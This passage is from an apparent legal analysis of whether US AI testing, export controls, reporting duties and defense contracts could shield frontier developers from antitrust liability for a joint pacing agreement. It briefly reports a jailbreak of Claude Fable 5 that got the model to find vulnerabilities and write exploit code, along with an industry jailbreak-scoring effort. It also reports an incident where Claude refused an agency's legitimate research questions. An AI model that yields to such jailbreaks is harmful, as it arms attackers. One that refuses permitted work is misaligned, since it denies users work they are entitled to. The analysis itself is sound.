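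By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reports that the center still had no permanent head and was allocated only $10 million a year. Two former officials told the reporter that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

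By mid-October the center also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although it had signed its agreements with developers as CAISI. The change did not bring new powers. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed "voluntary agreements" and "voluntary standards" among the center's tasks.

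### Whether testing became compulsory in 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* mentions press reports from May that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model. President Trump chose a voluntary scheme instead, and on June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

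The order gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA) and only a consulting role to NIST. Several agencies were to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models.

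The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

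Federal officials held up some releases in 2026, but CAISI did not make those decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the administration's decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay, then approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI's evaluators seem to have tested the Anthropic technology a few days before it went offline but to have had little influence on what happened. Transformer says this is because nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them.

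In October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. One practice, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is to assess the risks before a training run, and to start or resume the run only when the organization's leaders are satisfied. This is federal advice on when to pause, but each company can follow it without consulting its rivals.

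Congress has considered two proposals to strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee marked up in late June, would write the center's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would move CAISI out of NIST and let it license private organizations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Transformer's account of the two proposals does not mention any power to approve agreements among developers, so it is not clear that passing them would help a pacing agreement. Neither had passed by July. On November 18 Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, was still urging Congress to pass AI safety legislation, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks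 During Testing*.

### Applying the test to NIST and CAISI

NIST's AI statute does not mention antitrust, so a court would have to consider whether it implies immunity. The argument for immunity is weak because NIST has no power over agreements among developers, and CAISI cannot forbid, require or approve anything that even one developer does. If CAISI's evaluators concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the developer could release it the next day without breaking any NIST rule. The defendants in *Silver* and *Otter Tail* lost even though the regulators in those cases had more power than NIST has.

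An executive order cannot fill this gap, because implied immunity depends on what Congress intended. Even if one could, Executive Order 14409 would not help much. In *Otter Tail* the Supreme Court gave weight to the history that Congress had considered compulsory duties and dropped them. A judge would probably take Trump's refusal to authorize licensing as confirmation that federal testing of AI models is voluntary, though the refusal is not evidence of what Congress intended.

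CAISI has been active, but its powers are limited. A defendant could point to its more than 40 evaluations, but *Credit Suisse* requires regulation of the general kind of conduct challenged in the complaint, which here would be a joint promise to slow down. CAISI evaluates models, and none of its listed tasks involves reviewing agreements between developers. NIST also runs an AI consortium, but its six task groups work on how to measure and evaluate AI systems. CAISI's silence about pacing would not help the defendant either, because no statute makes joint pacing legal whenever NIST doesn't object.

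It is also hard to see how NIST's demands could conflict with Section 1. NIST demands nothing of developers that decline testing, and those that take part can fix whatever the evaluators find without involving their competitors. A court could prohibit a pacing agreement without disrupting any testing agreement.

A court would also be reluctant to dismiss the antitrust suit because NIST's AI statute does not require the agency to consider competition between developers. CAISI does assess "the state of international AI competition", but that means rivalry between countries. Another reason is that a customer who paid more or waited longer because of a pacing agreement could not get compensation through CAISI.

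As for the regulated area, safety testing and technical standards are clearly part of NIST's work, but limiting the industry's rate of progress is not. Lutnick's statement gave CAISI the job of enhancing American innovation, and the June order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation" through burdensome regulation. Developers who agreed to go slower would have trouble arguing that their agreement is necessary for this program to work.

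### Acting on the advice of a body that cannot give orders

In *National Gerimedical Hospital and Gerontology Center v. Blue Cross of Kansas City* (1981), the Supreme Court dealt with a private company that had acted on an advisory body's findings. The background was a 1974 health planning law. Congress thought hospitals were overspending on buildings and equipment and often putting them in the wrong places, so the law set up local planning bodies, provided for state agencies to approve new construction, and called for federal guidelines on the supply of health facilities.

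The local planning body for Kansas City was a private nonprofit with federal funding. It decided that the area had too many hospital beds and announced that it would not approve any more. Blue Cross, which ran health plans there, accepted a new hospital only if it met a clear local need, and it relied on the planning body to judge that. National Gerimedical, a new hospital, did not seek the planning body's approval because it had no chance of getting it, and Blue Cross turned it away. This was a serious handicap, because every other acute-care hospital in the area belonged to the Blue Cross plan, and Blue Cross paid only 80% of the cost when its subscribers used a hospital outside the plan.

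The hospital sued, alleging a wrongful refusal to deal and a conspiracy between Blue Cross and the planning body. Two lower courts found that Blue Cross was immune. The trial judge reasoned that allowing antitrust suits against private parties who helped carry out the law's aims would frustrate those aims.

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Powell, who had also written the opinion granting immunity in *NASD*, found that no regulator had compelled or approved Blue Cross's decision. The planning body had no regulatory authority over hospitals or insurers, and there was no reason to think Congress had relied on insurers to enforce the body's advice. Even the best of motives would not have made Blue Cross immune. The Court also refused to create a blanket exemption for everything companies did in response to health planning. *Antitrust Implications of Health Planning* (2021), a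 comment on the case, agrees that there was no blanket exemption and no specific immunity for activity outside a federal regulatory scheme.

If several frontier developers agreed not to release any model that did badly in a CAISI evaluation, they would be doing roughly what Blue Cross did, turning official advice into a rule with commercial consequences. CAISI is a federal office, while the planning body was a private corporation, which might help the developers a little. Their position would be worse in most other ways. Blue Cross could point to an elaborate statute meant to restrain investment, and to the planning body's finding on the exact issue, the number of beds. Congress has not asked NIST to restrain investment in AI, and CAISI has not published a finding that AI development is too fast. The developers would also be competitors agreeing on output, whereas Blue Cross was an insurer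 turning down a hospital.

Powell suggested that immunity might be necessary in a different case, such as one where a planning body had expressly urged hospitals to cooperate to save money. CAISI could try to create such a case by publicly recommending a joint pause. But Powell was discussing a statute in which Congress had concluded that competition did not work well in parts of health care and had set up planning as a partial substitute. NIST's AI statute contains no such judgment about AI, and a recommendation from CAISI could not supply one.

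### Companies that write their own standards

Developers could also work through a private standards body, perhaps with NIST's encouragement, since supporting voluntary standards is one of NIST's duties under the statute. Most such work is probably lawful. Abbott, the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021, argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026) that common testing methods and safety standards for AI ordinarily help competition, provided that companies do not use safety as a pretext for a cartel or for excluding rivals. Congress has given standards bodies some protection, but two Supreme Court decisions show that their work is not immune simply because it concerns safety or because governments rely on it.

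*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Hydrolevel had designed a version with a time delay. An executive at a competing company was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society about time delays, and the subcommittee's chairman prepared the answer, which implied that such devices were unsafe. The competitor's sales staff then showed the answer to customers. The Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved their scheme or gained from it. A testing body that borrows experts from frontier developers would run the same risk if one of those experts used the body's name against a rival's model.

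In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the standard was a model electrical code that many state and local governments routinely adopted as law. A proposal would have allowed plastic tubing for electrical wires as an alternative to steel. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. One of the companies claimed the immunity that protects people who petition the government. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result, and no government had given it official authority. By the same reasoning, a self-interested safety standard would not become immune if developers later persuaded NIST to recommend it or a state to adopt it.

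In both cases the standard kept a competitor's product out of the market. AI developers could do the same with a safety threshold that only the largest companies can afford to meet. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, makes a similar point about companies that help to set the threshold for a rival's release. A pacing agreement that bound every developer equally would instead harm buyers by delaying all the developers' products. Proving that the standard was neutral between competitors would help the developers against a charge of exclusion, but not against the objection that they had limited output.

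### The case for treating testing as supervision

The best argument for immunity is that federal testing may amount to supervision in practice. Five developers have agreed to let federal evaluators examine their unreleased models, often with the safeguards removed. Executive Order 14409 adds a review period of up to 30 days for the most capable models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), says the order is voluntary in form but creates "significant institutional architecture". A company might also hesitate to refuse an administration that had already blocked two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. In *Gordon* the Supreme Court accepted informal pressure from the SEC as real supervision. A judge might see something similar here, and might worry that an antitrust judgment would make companies wary of working with federal testers. Abbott considers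 this kind of overdeterrence the most serious policy risk in the area.

The comparison with *Gordon* fails because the SEC could back its requests with statutory power, which CAISI cannot do. CAISI's evaluations also do not address coordination between companies. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, does not involve deciding whether two companies may delay their next training runs together.

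The lower courts in *National Gerimedical* accepted the worry about punishing cooperation, but the Supreme Court reversed them. The worry has less force for AI because a suit over pacing would not have to challenge the testing. Each developer's agreement with CAISI is a contract with the government, not a competitor. If plaintiffs did attack the testing, the companies could defend it without claiming immunity. Abbott himself asks for clearer guidance and safe harbors, and he would exclude naked agreements on output from them.

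A defendant would also have trouble proving that the supervision was active. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, the White House kept its testing framework from the public for at least the framework's first month, and CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. A judge could examine some of the secret material in private, but the defendant would still have to find in it a federal decision about joint pacing. Neither CAISI's list of tasks nor the order calls for anyone to make such a decision.

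## Commerce export controls and reporting duties

BIS, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department, but unlike NIST it can forbid a company to send something abroad, and a company that ignores it risks prosecution. In June 2026 Commerce used this power against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took both offline for 18 days. A developer looking for an AI regulator that resembles the SEC would therefore have a stronger case with BIS than with NIST. But BIS regulates transfers to foreign countries and foreign people, not the pace of development at home.

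### How export licensing works

According to Just Security, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is Commerce's main authority over exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items. Whether a company needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS can grant a license, refuse it or attach conditions.

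Export regulations cover technology as well as goods, and under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can also restrict a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Lawfare notes that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

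Anyone who willfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million, and individuals also face up to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Code also allows civil fines of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can revoke offenders' licenses or ban them from exporting.

### The rules on chips and model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the agency's October 2022 controls on advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term aim as limiting how much computing power companies headquartered in China can get to develop frontier models.

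In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added some model weights to the list of controlled items. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's architecture can run the model. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), except models whose weights the developer had published. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting trustworthy buyers have the best American models and chips.

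Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. BIS did not enforce the rule, though its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the text, including 4E091, in a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

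Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could have trained a model of any size in the United States. For a model above the 10^26 threshold, it would have needed a license only to send the weights abroad or give them to a foreign person. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights, though BIS can still try to restrict a particular model by letter.

Most of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did in 2026 concerned chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, set terms on which companies could sell China Nvidia's H200 chip and similar or weaker ones. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships for use in the United States, and foundries may not divert capacity from American customers to make chips for export. The buyer must screen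 its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. In April, BIS postponed a deadline in a separate rule on the checks that chip foundries make.

The November rule covers remote access more broadly. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent time on them in another country's data center. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips are going to a foreign data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The control can also reach chips already installed abroad if the data center starts using them to serve such customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)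 points out.

BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the authority for all of this. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. It had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its authority to remote access. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

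### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export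 controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

Commerce acted because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

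Commerce therefore used a binding federal power, but it is less clear that the power covered this case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both provisions that Commerce cited. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries and identified no such use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but it does not settle whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS itself explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release of it.

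Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay casts doubt on this reply by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can sometimes do that, with difficulty, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover the finished program.

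Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on what counts as an export. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Commerce Secretary Lutnick ended the suspension with a letter on June 30. The letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.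 Access returned on July 1.

### What BIS supervises

Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A defendant would want to quote this because it suggests that a federal official reviews frontier models and decides whether the public may have them. That role is much closer to what the SEC did in *Gordon* than anything CAISI does.

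The Act's licensing provisions contain no antitrust exemption, so a defendant would have to rely on implied immunity. (A separate part of the Act, which keeps American companies out of foreign boycotts, expressly preserves antitrust law.) BIS would score well on active exercise, since it writes detailed rules, decides license applications and punishes violations. But *Credit Suisse* requires authority over the conduct in the complaint, and export licensing covers only part of what frontier developers do:

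| Conduct | Does export licensing govern it? |
|---|---|
| Sending advanced chips to a foreign buyer | Yes, depending on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the use |
| Giving foreign nationals access to a particular model | Commerce claimed this power in June 2026, on doubtful authority |
| Training a larger model in the United States | No |
| Releasing a model to Americans | No, though a control on foreign users can have this effect |
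| Agreeing with rivals on when to train or release | No |

The Fable suspension complicates the fourth row because a defendant could cite it to argue that BIS controls domestic releases in practice. Americans also lost access to Fable 5, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations only after the government approved this on June 26. But the June 12 letter restricted access by foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans. Even if a court counted the practical effect, that effect was limited to two finished models from one company. Commerce did not tell Anthropic to stop training their successors, and its letter did not concern any agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI.

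As in *Otter Tail*, an agency's power over one activity does not displace antitrust law over a related one. BIS could bar all developers from offering a new model abroad and still have no authority over how quickly they build the next one. A joint refusal by developers to serve foreign customers would at least be closer to what BIS regulates.

A developer relying on the Fable letter to show that BIS supervises model releases would also have to argue that a foreigner who types a question into a chatbot is receiving an export. Few AI companies would want to win that argument, because winning would let Commerce shut down their products by letter. After *Loper Bright*, Commerce's view would probably carry little weight in court, since it appears to contradict the agency's earlier guidance on cloud computing.

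Export controls do not seem to conflict with Section 1 either. If BIS sent the same letter to five developers, each could apply for its own license or withdraw its own model without consulting the others.

The fine-line argument from *Credit Suisse* does not help much either. Export rules are about transfers, so a jury considering a pacing agreement would rarely need to interpret them, even though they are technical enough for a jury to misread.

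The purpose of the regulations is another obstacle to immunity. BIS describes part of its mission as "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", and its January conditions on sales to China were meant to keep American customers well supplied with chips. An agreement to slow American AI development would fit poorly with these goals, although its members could argue that a catastrophe would damage American leadership more than a slowdown would.

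Customers also get no protection from BIS that could replace an antitrust suit. Spencer Fane observes that Commerce imposed and lifted the Fable controls through letters to Anthropic, without notice to or input from the businesses that depended on the model. If the same customers later lost access because of a pacing agreement, BIS could not compensate them.

### The duty to report large training runs

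For a little over a year, the federal government claimed a power that did apply to domestic AI development. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed Commerce to use the DPA to require reports from companies that were training or intended to train the most powerful models. They had to describe their plans, explain how they protected the training process and the model weights from theft, and report the results of safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

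Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that BIS later used in the Diffusion Rule. No publicly known model had used that many when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun using the DPA to compel reports. BIS proposed a permanent reporting system that September. Companies would have had to tell BIS every quarter whether they planned to start a training run above the threshold, or acquire a large enough cluster, within the next six months. They would have had 30 days to answer BIS's follow-up questions. BIS had not adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

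The federal measures of 2026 did not restore the reporting duty. Executive Order 14409 relies on companies volunteering their models, and the monthly reports under the November chip rule come from hardware suppliers and cover shipments. Anthropic's promise to tell the government about malicious activity is closer to a duty, because Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke it. But the promise binds only Anthropic and does not require it to disclose its training plans.

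Even at its strongest, the reporting duty would have done little to support a claim of immunity. The DPA lets the President collect information about what American industry can supply for national defense, with subpoenas and penalties for companies that refuse. That power does not extend to approving or rejecting the plans companies report. Under the 2024 proposal, a company could have reported a training run of any size and started it without waiting for BIS to reply. If two companies had reported that they were delaying their runs together, BIS would have learned of a possible antitrust violation but would have had no authority under the reporting rule to permit it. The DPA does contain antitrust defenses, but they depend on procedures separate from these reports.

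Merger law shows that reporting a deal to the government is different from getting it approved. Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait before completing it. If neither agency objects, the merger can go ahead, but the statute expressly allows either agency to sue later. Companies that meet all the reporting and waiting requirements therefore still have no antitrust immunity.

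A defendant might respond by citing *Square D Co. v. Niagara Frontier Tariff Bureau* (1986), in which filing with an agency did protect companies. Shippers accused a group of trucking companies of conspiring to fix rates, and the Supreme Court refused to let the shippers recover triple damages because the companies had filed those rates with the Interstate Commerce Commission. However, the truckers were legally required to charge the rates they filed, and the commission could reject those rates. A developer that reported a training plan could have changed the plan the next day, and Commerce could not have rejected it. The Court also treated the rule as a limit on private damages, so the government could still have sued the truckers.

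AI companies could also cite *Gordon*, where a possible future conflict was enough for immunity. The DPA's power to collect information is still in force, and a later president could use it to bring back the reports. But a ban on pacing agreements would not make that power useless. Commerce could still collect the reports, and they might be more informative because each company would be describing a plan it had made for itself.

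### Private agreements alongside trade controls

Companies sometimes do more than a trade control requires and hold the government responsible for all of it. In *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962), the Supreme Court considered how far antitrust law still applies to the conduct that the control did not require.

The case was about vanadium, a metal used in steel alloys. Two defendants, Union Carbide and the Vanadium Corporation of America, controlled more than 90% of the American market, according to Quimbee's *Continental Ore Company v. Union Carbide and Carbon Corporation*. Continental Ore, a smaller company, had sold substantial amounts of vanadium products to a Canadian steel company, Atlas Steels, in 1942. The next year the Canadian government, which was rationing metals for the war, used a Canadian subsidiary of Union Carbide as its agent to buy vanadium and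 allocate it to steelmakers. Continental's sales to Atlas stopped. Continental alleged that the defendants had agreed with the subsidiary to shut it out, according to the appeals court opinion on vLex.

The lower courts refused to let the jury consider this episode because they regarded the subsidiary as an arm of the Canadian government. The Supreme Court disagreed and ordered a new trial. Canadian law had let the subsidiary choose its suppliers but had not required it to turn Continental away. Nothing indicated that any Canadian official had approved, or would have approved, a joint effort to monopolize vanadium. Continental objected to how a private company had used the discretion that wartime rationing gave it, not to the rationing itself.

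The case is an imperfect match for a pacing agreement because the controls were Canadian, so the Court did not have to reconcile the Sherman Act with another act of Congress, as it did in *Credit Suisse*. But the comparison is unfavorable to AI developers on the difference between what a government permits and what it compels. Union Carbide's subsidiary was officially appointed to run part of a government program, and the appointment did not protect the alleged agreement, while BIS has not appointed any frontier developer to decide how much AI the country should have.

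A milder modern example followed the Fable suspension, when Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. In his June 30 letter, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards. That commitment is not an order to agree on anything with competitors, and Anthropic itself describes the industry standard it hopes for as voluntary.

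Agreeing on how to measure a jailbreak is probably lawful without any immunity, but the partners also want the framework to cover how developers should respond. They could defend an agreement that each would patch a severe jailbreak quickly as reasonable. An agreement that everyone would withdraw similar models and postpone the next generation would limit output. *Continental Ore* suggests that the Fable letter would not excuse such an agreement, because Commerce had required Anthropic to get a license but had not required anyone to postpone anything.

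### Joint steps that a license compels

The claim to immunity is strongest if BIS makes joint action by companies a condition of a license. Under the January chip rule, an exporter restricts output because its license requires it to hold its Chinese shipments to half of its American volume, but it can comply without an agreement with a competitor. If two chipmakers also divided the Chinese customers between them, the license condition would not cover that agreement.

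The November rule could, in an unusual case, force competitors to cooperate. BIS adds up the computing power that restricted customers receive across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work as if they were one. If two rival companies ran linked sites, neither could tell whether it had passed the limit without learning how much capacity the other was selling to Chinese customers. A court that punished this exchange would be punishing the companies for complying with export law, the kind of conflict that justifies implied immunity. Under *Silver*, the protection would cover only the information they needed for the calculation, not a discussion of what to charge those customers.

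BIS could write something similar for frontier models. It might license two developers to serve foreign customers on condition that they warn each other about accounts that seem to be distilling their models. Neither could meet the condition alone, so the companies would have a good claim to immunity for the warnings if BIS had the authority to require a license. They would need the condition in writing, since a general request to cooperate on security would leave them as much discretion as Union Carbide's subsidiary had.

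BIS could come closest to protecting a pacing agreement with a license condition that delayed a release. Suppose that neither developer could offer its new model to foreigners until both had fixed the same security flaw. The condition would not require them to make Americans wait too, so agreeing to do that would be voluntary and would expose them to an antitrust suit. However, a court might accept that a company unable to separate its foreign users from its American ones, as Anthropic was in June, had to delay everywhere, but only until it found a way to check nationality, and only for the model that the license covered.

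## Defense contracts

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI from several frontier developers. In early 2026 it demanded that one of them, Anthropic, drop its limits on military use of its models, and it excluded the company from defense work when Anthropic refused. The department was acting as a demanding customer and wasn't regulating what its suppliers do elsewhere, so the dispute doesn't show that the government already controls the industry, as a defendant in an antitrust case could argue.

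### What the department buys, and on what terms

In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. CDAO (2025) described the work as developing agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little direction) for combat, intelligence and administration. The office called its approach "commercial-first", so the department mostly adapts products the companies already sell.

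The military also gets AI through other companies. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, on partners' platforms. That August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches.

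Anthropic's lawsuit against the department made many of its terms public:

- **Use.** By January 2026 the policy for defense users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only as contract terms, because it could neither see the military's prompts nor shut down a deployed model.
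- **Security.** The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It also cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work in the cloud.
- **Testing.** The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic, unlike other model-makers, refused this standard. OpenAI announced a deal with the department around the time the department broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safety layer in that deal "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in criticizing a rival, but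 the episode suggests that the companies were competing over safety terms, and Section 1 protects that sort of rivalry.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, without usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human involvement, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

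On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A few days later Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

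The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems when an "adversary" might sabotage them. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. She wrote that Congress had been worried about covert sabotage, not about a company that argued openly over its contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Part of her evidence was an email to Amodei from Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation. The day after the designation became final, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

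The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), defines the risk more broadly, as sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under this statute 2–1.

The D.C. Circuit did not require proof of bad intent. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the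 model and could influence it through training. The majority also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had discussed what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

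On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation and the government-wide ban, while the second designation still lets the department keep Anthropic out of its own contracts.

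### How far a buyer's control reaches

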